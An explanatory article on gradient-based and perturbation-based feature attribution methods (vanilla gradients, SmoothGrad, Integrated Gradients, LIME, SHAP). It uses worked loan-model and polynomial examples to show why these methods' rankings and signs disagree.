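# How gradient-based attribution methods rank features, and why their rankings disagree with each other and with SHAP and LIME

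## What is a feature attribution, and what does it mean to rank features by it?

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Most users then sort the parts by score and look at the top of the list. Common methods include vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which use derivatives, and LIME and SHAP, which mostly alter the input and record how the output changes. These methods often rank the parts differently for the same model and input, and sometimes one gives a part a positive score while another gives it a negative score.

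### One model and one applicant

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until it fits past cases, and after that the function stays fixed. A classifier with several classes computes one score per class, and an attribution applies to one of those scores at a time.

Take an invented bank model, simple enough to work by hand, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

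score = 5 × income − 4 × debt + 3 × years in current job

The bank lends to anyone who scores 150 or more. The average applicant earns 40, owes 20 and has held the same job for 12 years, so they score 200 − 80 + 36 = 156 and get a loan. Another applicant earns 30, owes 5 and has been in the job for 2 years. They score 150 − 20 + 6 = 136, so the bank refuses, and they ask why.

An answer to this question is a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction, and a post hoc one, because it comes after training and doesn't change the model. A global explanation would describe how the model treats applicants in general, which can be a poor guide to any one of them. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to separate the iris species versicolor from setosa and virginica. The explanation was that setosa flowers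 have smaller petals than versicolor and virginica flowers have larger ones. Averaging over the whole dataset can cancel out such opposite effects.

An attribution also describes the model, and it describes the world only to the extent that the model represents the world correctly. Income raises the score in the formula above, but this doesn't show that a pay rise would make anyone more likely to repay. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

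### What a derivative gives, and what a baseline adds

The derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In the bank's formula, the derivatives are +5 for income, −4 for debt, and +3 for years in the job. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues explain that the sign of each entry shows whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

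Most models have no such readable formula. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman justified using gradients on image classifiers by starting from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network's score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, but near a given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that linear function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, taken at that image.

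The derivative only describes how the score changes close to the applicant's actual values. Suppose the bank's score stopped falling once income dropped below 35. At an income of 30 the derivative would then be zero, even though the low income had still lowered the applicant's score by 25 points relative to the average. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in image networks, where an important feature may have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the input in question. In the linear model, without that cutoff, the derivatives are the same for every applicant, so the vanilla gradient explains every refusal and every acceptance with the same three numbers.

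Comparing the input with a reference input avoids this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from how people assign blame. When we call something a cause, we have in mind what would have happened without it. A trained model usually needs a value for every feature, so we can't delete the income column and run the model again. Instead, a stand-in value has to represent the feature's absence, and the reference input made of these values is called the baseline. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. For tables, common choices are the average of each column or a sample of real rows.

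With the average applicant as the baseline, the gap between this applicant's score of 136 and the average applicant's 156 can be divided among the three features. Earning 10 less than average lowers the score by 50 points, owing 15 less raises it by 60, and having 10 fewer years in the job lowers it by 30. These amounts, −50, +60 and −30, add up to the gap of −20. They are also the applicant's SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its difference from its average.

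The scores for the same model and prediction can change with the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

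### Columns, tokens, pixels and superpixels

What counts as a feature depends on the data. In a table it is a column, such as income. In text it is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. In an image it is usually a pixel, so even a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 features. A single feature can enter the model as several numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and a gradient method produces a derivative for each. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's score. Text models represent each token as a long list of numbers, so the user must also choose how to combine those derivatives into one score.

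LIME normally works on coarser units. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that no reader can make sense of an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. For images they therefore use superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and show only ten in one example.

A ranking of pixels can't be compared directly with a ranking of superpixels, because the two have no items in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran into this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, when they compared six methods on images. They used superpixels to compare LIME with KernelSHAP, a SHAP estimator that also alters the input. They compared the gradient methods only with one another, on pixels.

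### Size, rank and sign

Each score has a size and a sign. Features are normally ranked by absolute size, so in the breakdown of the loan refusal, debt comes first (+60), income second (−50) and years in the job third (−30). The top feature has the largest effect in either direction, so it is not always a reason for the decision. In this example, debt ranks first even though it counted in the applicant's favor.

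The sign of an attribution shows whether a feature counts for or against an output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu. The signs of two attributions are comparable only if both concern the same output, since a feature that lowers an approval score raises the corresponding refusal score. Baehrens and colleagues use two conventions in one paper. Their general definition takes the derivative of the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, while their definition for two-class problems takes the derivative of the probability of the positive class. If two attributions have opposite signs, they may simply concern different outputs, which is worth checking first.

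Some methods discard the sign of the attribution. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, used absolute values to "rank the pixels" by their influence on a class score. This can make sense for photographs, where the sign may depend on the background rather than on what the object is. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. In a loan decision, however, the applicant also wants to know whether a feature raised or lowered the chance of approval.

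### Methods that use gradients and methods that alter the input

Gradient methods need a model whose output has useful derivatives, and access to those derivatives. The most basic is the vanilla gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for deep image networks in 2013, crediting Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in March 2017, collects gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues published that June, averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input.

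The other family treats the model as a black box. These methods feed in altered copies of the input, with a word missing or a superpixel greyed out, and use the outputs to compute a score for each feature. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, one such method, in February 2016. Lundberg and Lee followed with SHAP in May 2017, borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP belongs partly to both families, since some of its estimators, such as GradientSHAP, use gradients.

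Black-box methods have an advantage with decision trees, which are common in lending. A tree sends an input down a series of branches, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. *TREX* (2020) describes the path as ending in a single leaf, whose value is the tree's prediction. An ensemble combines many trees. In an example from the same paper, one tree gives 5 and another gives 3.8, for a total prediction of 8.8. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) classes such ensembles as simple functions, whose output is constant within regions of the input and jumps at the borders. If the nearest threshold for income is 35, raising an applicant's income from 30 to 30.001 leaves the applicant in the same leaf with the same score. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds.

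*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a zero derivative reveals nothing about the tree. Given any tree with a split exactly at the input and any finite set of data points, moving the split slightly produces a tree that has no split there but makes the same predictions on all of those points. Learning that the gradient is zero therefore rules out none of the predictions a tree could make on them. Krishna and colleagues accordingly applied only LIME and KernelSHAP to their random forest and gradient-boosted trees, and kept the gradient methods for logistic regression and neural networks.

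### Two answers to one refusal

Here are the two explanations of the loan refusal side by side, with each feature's rank in brackets.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Vanilla gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | +5 (1) | −50 (2) |
| Debt (thousands) | 5 | 20 | −4 (2) | +60 (1) |
| Years in job | 2 | 12 | +3 (3) | −30 (3) |

The vanilla gradient ranks income first and gives debt a negative score, while SHAP ranks debt first and gives it a positive score. The other two features also have opposite signs under the two methods. A loan officer who saw only the gradient scores would tell the applicant that income matters most and that debt counts against people. If the officer saw only the SHAP scores, the explanation would be that low debt was the strongest point in the application.

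Both lists are correct. The −4 is a rate, meaning that another thousand dollars of debt would lower the score by four points, while the +60 is the number of points this applicant has gained by owing less than the average. Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as its baseline also gives −50, +60 and −30, so the two kinds of list don't correspond to the two families of methods.

Raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because the gradient is in points per thousand dollars, SHAP values are in points, and LIME's coefficients are on a scale of their own. A score for debt that is fifteen times as large under SHAP therefore doesn't mean that debt is fifteen times as important under SHAP. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods can't be directly compared. They expected methods to agree on the top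 features, their order and their signs, so comparisons between methods use ranks and signs. Ranks can still depend on the units, though. If the bank recorded income in dollars and left the other columns alone, the derivative for income would shrink from 5 to 0.005 and income would drop to last place in the gradient's ranking, while its SHAP value would stay at −50.

When the model is a three-term formula, anyone can work out why two rankings conflict. A neural network has no such formula to check against, so the user is left with two conflicting rankings. One of the data scientists had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed positively to a loan denial and another in which it contributed negatively. The data scientist would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation, but not the second.

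## How do vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score features?

Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (IG) differ in where they take the derivatives of the model's output. The bank's formula has the same derivatives everywhere, so averaging them over several places changes nothing. A function with some curvature brings out the differences, and this one is still small enough to work by hand:

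f = 6x₁ − x₁² + x₂²x₃ + 0.25x₃

For the input x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 6, the output is 24 − 16 + 6 + 1.5 = 15.5. At the baseline, where every feature is 0, the output is 0. The effect of x₁ doesn't depend on the other features. Raising x₁ from 0 increases the output until x₁ reaches 3, then reduces it. The effects of x₂ and x₃ partly depend on each other, because the term x₂²x₃ is zero unless both are non-zero.

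### The vanilla gradient

To compute a vanilla gradient, the user runs the input through the network and picks one output. Backpropagation, which also supplies derivatives during training, then goes back through the layers from that output to the features, combining derivatives by the chain rule. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass per image, however many pixels it had. They differentiated the class score rather than the probability computed from it. Class probabilities add up to 1, so one class can become more probable just because the scores of the others fall.

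For the example, the derivatives are:

- for x₁: 6 − 2x₁ = −2
- for x₂: 2x₂x₃ = 12
- for x₃: x₂² + 0.25 = 1.25

By absolute size the order is x₂, x₁, x₃, or 2-1-3 for short.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether large derivatives fall on the object in a photograph. They entered a 2013 competition for locating objects, using a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. Their system had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The gradient clearly holds some information about the object's location, although a separate step that grouped pixels by colour helped fill in the object's outline.

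Later methods are meant to fix two defects of the vanilla gradient. One is saturation, where the output stays flat as a feature changes, as it did for income below 35 in one version of the bank's model. The other is noise, which tends to make gradient maps of images look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem random.

### Gradient × input

The simplest modification multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

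score for feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives −8, 12 and 7.5 in the example, again in the order 2-1-3. For a linear model, the product is the feature's term in the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners often inspect it for this reason when debugging such models. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as an approximation to the effect of setting the feature to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant between the feature's current value and zero.

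The score predicts the effect of setting a feature to 0 more accurately for some features than for others. Setting x₃ to 0 lowers the output by 7.5, exactly as its score predicts, because the function is linear in x₃. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 6, half of what its score predicts. The score of −8 for x₁ has the wrong sign. It implies that setting x₁ to 0 would raise the output by 8, but the output would fall by 8, from 15.5 to 7.5. The sign is wrong because the slope is −2 at x₁ = 4 but positive over most of the range between 0 and 4.

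Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a score of 0 to a feature whose value is 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the product can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognizes it correctly. They also found that multiplying makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph rather than the model.

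### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle came from derivatives that fluctuate with tiny changes in the input. When they gradually added imperceptible noise to one image, the network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. If the gradient at one point partly reflects these fluctuations, its average over nearby points should be more informative.

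SmoothGrad estimates that average by sampling:

score for feature i = (1/n) × the sum of ∂f/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of x

Each copy is x plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each feature. The user chooses σ and the number of copies, n, then averages the gradients computed at each copy. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the gap between the largest and smallest values in the input. For their main image network, 10% to 20% usually gave a good picture, though the best level varied with the image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

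With σ = 1, which is 20% of the gap between 6 and 1, the expected scores in the example are −2, 12 and 2.25. The noise cancels out of the first two derivatives. The third contains x₂², and the average of (1 + noise)² is 1 + σ² = 2, so the score rises from 1.25 to 2.25. This moves x₃ just ahead of x₁, so the order becomes 2-3-1.

Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's output averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction, so the 2.25 isn't a poor estimate of 1.25.

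Those are expected scores, and a real run has sampling error. In the example, with 50 copies, x₁ would move back ahead of x₃ in roughly three runs out of ten. When two scores are close, a stable ranking can require a larger sample than a stable picture does.

The noise can also push inputs outside their valid range. In the example, about one copy in six has a negative x₂, which would be impossible if x₂ were a count or a pixel's brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such out-of-range samples add noise to SmoothGrad's maps, and reports that their proportion reached 12.62% in one experiment.

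In the original paper, Smilkov and colleagues visually inspected maps for 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the vanilla gradient and IG. They acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare the maps with. A cleaner map could still misrepresent what the network computes. Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood also does little to correct for saturation if the output is flat throughout that neighbourhood.

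### Integrated Gradients

IG addresses saturation by looking at the whole way from the baseline to the input, including the part where the feature was still having an effect. With x′ for the baseline, the score is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the features move in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line. Multiplying this average by the feature's total change converts it from a rate into an amount of output.

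Computers replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. The version in the original paper works as follows with four steps:

| α | Point (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ | Derivative for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1, 0.25, 1.5) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (3, 0.75, 4.5) | 0 | 6.75 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | (4, 1, 6) | −2 | 12 | 1.25 |
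| Average | | 1 | 5.625 | 0.71875 |
| Average × distance | | 4 | 5.625 | 4.3125 |

The derivatives in the row for α = 1 are the vanilla gradient, and those at the three earlier points count just as much in the average. Four steps are too few, however. The exact integrals are:

- for x₁: 4 × ∫(6 − 8α) dα = 4 × 2 = 8
- for x₂: 1 × ∫12α² dα = 4
- for x₃: 6 × ∫(α² + 0.25) dα = 6 × 7/12 = 3.5

The true order is 1-2-3, while the four-step approximation gives 2-3-1. Users can detect the error by adding up the scores. The exact scores sum to 15.5, the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but the four-step scores sum to only 13.94. Twenty steps give a total of 15.16 and the right order. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise users to add steps if the sum doesn't match. For a highly non-linear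 translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 steps by default and places them by the more efficient Gauss–Legendre rule. Its *Integrated Gradients* guide shows how to get the approximation error along with the scores. With only one step, the original paper's sum uses just the gradient at the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then gradient × input if the baseline is zero. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that the integral also approaches gradient × input as the stretch of line shrinks towards the input, and that SmoothGrad approaches the vanilla gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

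The user also has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal, so they use a black image for vision models. A near-zero score doesn't guarantee this, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and features of the microscope would then affect the explanation. For text, they use a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms, so the zero vector can stand for a word with no importance.

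Captum also uses a baseline of zeros if the user doesn't supply one. IG gives a score of 0 to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with this default it can't show that a zero-valued feature matters. Gradient × input has the same limitation.

### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, which are properties that an attribution method ought to have. They chose this approach because they could find no test on data that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. For example, a test could alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output fell, but the output might fall only because the altered images looked unlike anything the network had seen in training.

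**Sensitivity** requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The paper's counterexample for the vanilla gradient is a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the vanilla gradient gives the only feature a score of 0. IG averages the slope along the line from the baseline x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

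The larger example shows that the other two gradient methods fail as well. If x₁ is changed from 4 to 3, where its curve peaks, the output differs by 9 points from the output at x₁ = 0 with the other features unchanged. But the derivative for x₁ is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, so gradient × input is also 0. SmoothGrad's expected score is 0 too, because the positive slopes on one side of the peak cancel the negative slopes on the other. IG gives x₁ a score of 9. Sensitivity also requires a score of 0 for any feature that the function doesn't depend on, and all four methods satisfy this requirement.

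**Implementation invariance** means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged. Without it, an explanation could depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. The four gradient methods have this property because derivatives depend only on the function. DeepLIFT, an older rival that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, lacks it. The paper's example uses these two networks, which compute the same function of u and v:

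- ReLU(ReLU(u) − 1 − ReLU(v))
- ReLU(ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(v))

At u = 3 and v = 1, with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. IG satisfies it because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the derivative times the feature's total change from baseline to input. Adding up these rates along the line gives the total change in output, and IG keeps each feature's part separate. Gradient × input adds up to 11.5 in the example instead of 15.5, and in general is complete only for linear models. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad scores are rates, so their sum does not represent a change in output.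 Completeness implies the first part of sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change.

Other methods share these properties with IG. Integrating gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total, but may divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This is a good argument for the straight line over other single paths. They concede that averaging the scores from several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and the Shapley values behind SHAP are an average of this kind.

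### What a positive or negative score means

For the example, the four methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 6 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | −2 | 12 | 1.25 | 2-1-3 |
| Gradient × input | −8 | 12 | 7.5 | 2-1-3 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 (expected) | −2 | 12 | 2.25 | 2-3-1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 1-2-3 |

IG ranks x₁ first with a positive score, while the other three methods give it a negative score. The vanilla gradient's sign shows whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly from its current value. Raising x₁ from 4 to 4.1 lowers the output by 0.21, so the negative sign is correct. SmoothGrad's sign has the same meaning, but for the gradient averaged over nearby inputs.

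IG's sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline. As x₁ went from 0 to 4, it added 9 points and then took 1 away, so +8 is also correct. The sign depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the baseline. In the bank's formula, more income always raises the score, but IG gave the applicant −50 for income because they earned less than the average applicant.

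When features act together, a feature's IG score doesn't measure the effect of removing it. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 6, but x₂'s IG score is 4. Those 6 points come from the term x₂²x₃, which needs both features, and IG assigns 4 of them to x₂ and 2 to x₃.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) calls scores that measure the output's sensitivity to a feature local attributions, and scores that measure a feature's contribution to the output global attributions, although both concern a single prediction. It gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. A person deciding where to put the next dollar needs the derivatives, 1.05 and 10. But which investment accounts for most of the capital also depends on how much went into each.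 Someone who put 20,000 into the first and 500 into the second would get 21,000 from the first and 5,000 from the second.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. An IG score of +8 represents 8 of the 15.5 points, and a negative score would represent points that the other features had to make up. Gradient × input scores have the same units but are not guaranteed to satisfy completeness, as the −8 for x₁ illustrates.

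### One score for each word or pixel

In the example each feature is a single number, but a language model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding, and each entry of that vector has its own derivative. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways of combining these derivatives into one score per word: adding them up, taking their L2 norm (the length of the gradient vector), and taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient × input added up over the entries.

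The choice can change both the order and the signs. Here are two words with invented embeddings of two entries each:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Sum | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (−1, 1) | (3, −4) | −1 | 5 | −7 |
| funny | (1, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 3 |

The sum ranks "funny" first, while the L2 norm and the dot product rank "slow" first. The norm can't be negative, so it also doesn't show that the dot products have opposite signs. For IG, summing the entries preserves completeness, because the word scores still add up to the change in output, but taking a norm does not. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) includes an L2 version even for gradient × input, whose entries are signed.

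The same choice arises when combining the scores for a pixel's three colour values. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value, but Sundararajan and colleagues combined the IG scores across the colours and kept the signs for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The inside of each lesion got negative scores and its edge got positive ones. They interpreted this as the network focusing on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown that the lesions mattered, but not that their insides and edges had opposite signs.

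SmoothGrad's ranking also depends on whether the user drops the sign before or after averaging. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) computes a norm for each noisy copy and then averages the norms. Doing the same with absolute values in the worked example gives expected scores of about 2.33, 14.0 and 2.25. The order returns to 2-1-3 because the positive and negative slopes for x₁ no longer cancel. Sarpong and Commey note that this version is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

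Software can drop the sign without the user noticing. Captum's function for the vanilla gradient returns absolute values by default, so it would report x₁'s gradient as +2 instead of −2. A user who compared that with IG's +8 might wrongly conclude that the two methods agree on the direction.

For text, keeping the gradient's sign isn't always enough to show whether a word raises or lowers the prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) applied several methods to a sentiment model's prediction for a review containing the word "questionable". Every method gave the word a large score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. The two gradient norms can't be negative, and the mean of the gradient's entries, which can be, was not negative for this word. The mean's sign shows whether the model's output would rise or fall if every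 entry of the word's embedding increased by the same small amount, which needn't correspond to using a more positive word or leaving the word out.

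## How do LIME and SHAP score features, and how do their rankings differ on the same prediction?

LIME and KernelSHAP both switch some features off, record the output, and repeat this with other combinations. The function from the gradient methods is small enough to try every combination:

f = 6x₁ − x₁² + x₂²x₃ + 0.25x₃

The input is again x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 6. A feature keeps its value when it is on and takes its baseline value of 0 when it is off.

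| Features on | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ | 8 |
| x₂ | 0 |
| x₃ | 1.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 8 |
| x₁, x₃ | 9.5 |
| x₂, x₃ | 7.5 |
| all three | 15.5 |

Switching on x₁ adds 8 points regardless of the other features. Switching on x₃ by itself adds 1.5. The model adds another 6 points only when x₂ and x₃ are both on, so their scores depend on how a method divides those points.

### LIME step by step

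The algorithm from Ribeiro and colleagues works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of switches, one for each word or superpixel, all of them on.
2. Make altered copies by switching features off at random. The original version first draws how many features to keep, then which ones.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
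5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the switches, choosing the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors.
6. Report the coefficients as the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K features. They first select these with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and only the selected features get a coefficient in the final fit. A LIME ranking may therefore stop after ten features, with all the others tied at zero.

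The example has only eight possible copies, so there is no need to sample. If they all have equal weight, a feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For x₂ this is 7.75 − 4.75 = 3. The coefficients for x₁ and x₃ are 8 and 4.5, so the order is 1-3-2. The linear model also has an intercept of −1.5, so it predicts 14 for the original input instead of 15.5. Its other seven predictions are also off by 1.5, because adding up separate effects can't reproduce the 6 points that appear only when x₂ and x₃ are both on.

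Weighting copies by closeness changes the scores. If D is the straight-line distance between a copy's list of switches and the original's, then D² is the number of features that are off, and each feature that is off multiplies the copy's weight by the same factor. With a factor of one half, the scores become 8, 4 and 5.5. Copies with most features on now count for more, and in those copies x₂ and x₃ more often increase each other's effect. The order is still 1-3-2, but the scores add up to 17.5, 2 more than the model's output.

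The choice of which parts of the input to switch on and off also limits what LIME can detect. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. Greying out superpixels can't explain this prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

### On/off switches or Gaussian noise

A number such as income has no obvious "off" value, unlike a word, which can be deleted. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes how the LIME library handles this in tables. By default, the library divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles and fits the linear model to indicators of bin membership. The score for income then measures the effect of being in the applicant's income bin rather than another. If the user turns binning off, the coefficient is instead a local slope per standard deviation of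 the feature, so two people's LIME scores for the same applicant can measure different quantities.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simple version of the slope kind, which they call C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It needs no closeness weights, because Gaussian noise already puts most copies near the input, and it doesn't limit the number of features. With many copies, the score approaches

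score for feature i = covariance of f(a) and aᵢ / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In the example with σ = 1, this gives −2, 12 and 2.25. The score for x₁ is negative because the output tends to be lower in copies where x₁ is above 4. Hardly any copies come near x₁ = 0, so the 8 points that x₁ adds relative to the baseline don't affect the result. SmoothGrad's expected scores are the same, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in expectation for any function if they use the same noise.

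C-LIME ranks the features 2-3-1, the reverse of the ranking from LIME with on/off switches. A user who sees only "LIME" in a report can't tell which of the two rankings to expect.

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues observed that C-LIME needs more samples than SmoothGrad. In the example, C-LIME needs about 900 noisy copies to order x₁ and x₃ as reliably as SmoothGrad does with 50. But C-LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without useful derivatives.

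### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory rule behind SHAP in 1953. Imagine switching the features on one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it comes on, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With M features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are on, the formula is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

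The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x₂ in the example, the terms are:

- after no other feature: 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 0
- after x₁ only: 1/6 × (8 − 8) = 0
- after x₃ only: 1/6 × (7.5 − 1.5) = 1
- after x₁ and x₃: 1/3 × (15.5 − 9.5) = 2

The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore 3. The value of x₁ is 8, because it adds 8 in every order. The feature x₃ adds 1.5 if it comes before x₂ and 7.5 if it comes after, so its value is 4.5. The three values add up to 15.5, and the order is 1-3-2. Shapley values split the 6 shared points equally, whereas IG gives 4 of them to x₂ and 2 to x₃. This is the only difference between the two methods here, and it swaps second and third place.

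Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by proving that they are the only additive scores that meet three requirements. The scores must satisfy completeness, as IG's do. A feature missing from the input must score 0. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination, its score must not fall.

The proof takes v(S) as given, but v(S) can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. This is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP usually fills in the missing features from a set of background rows and averages the outputs. That can produce impossible applicants: if S includes age but not years in the job, a 22-year-old may be given 30 years of service from a background row. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are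 independent, and otherwise lead to different Shapley values.

### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula uses every combination of features, and 20 features already have more than a million. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model to a sample of combinations, as LIME does, but with different weights. A combination with k of the M features on has the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and no limit on the number of features, a regression over all combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all features are off or all are on. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats these two cases as constraints, so the linear model must match the output at both the baseline and the input. The other six combinations in the example each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives 8, 3 and 4.5.

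With ten features, SHAP's weights are no longer equal. A combination with one or nine features on has 70 times the weight of a combination with five on. LIME's closeness weights are instead largest when nearly all features are on and smallest when nearly all are off.

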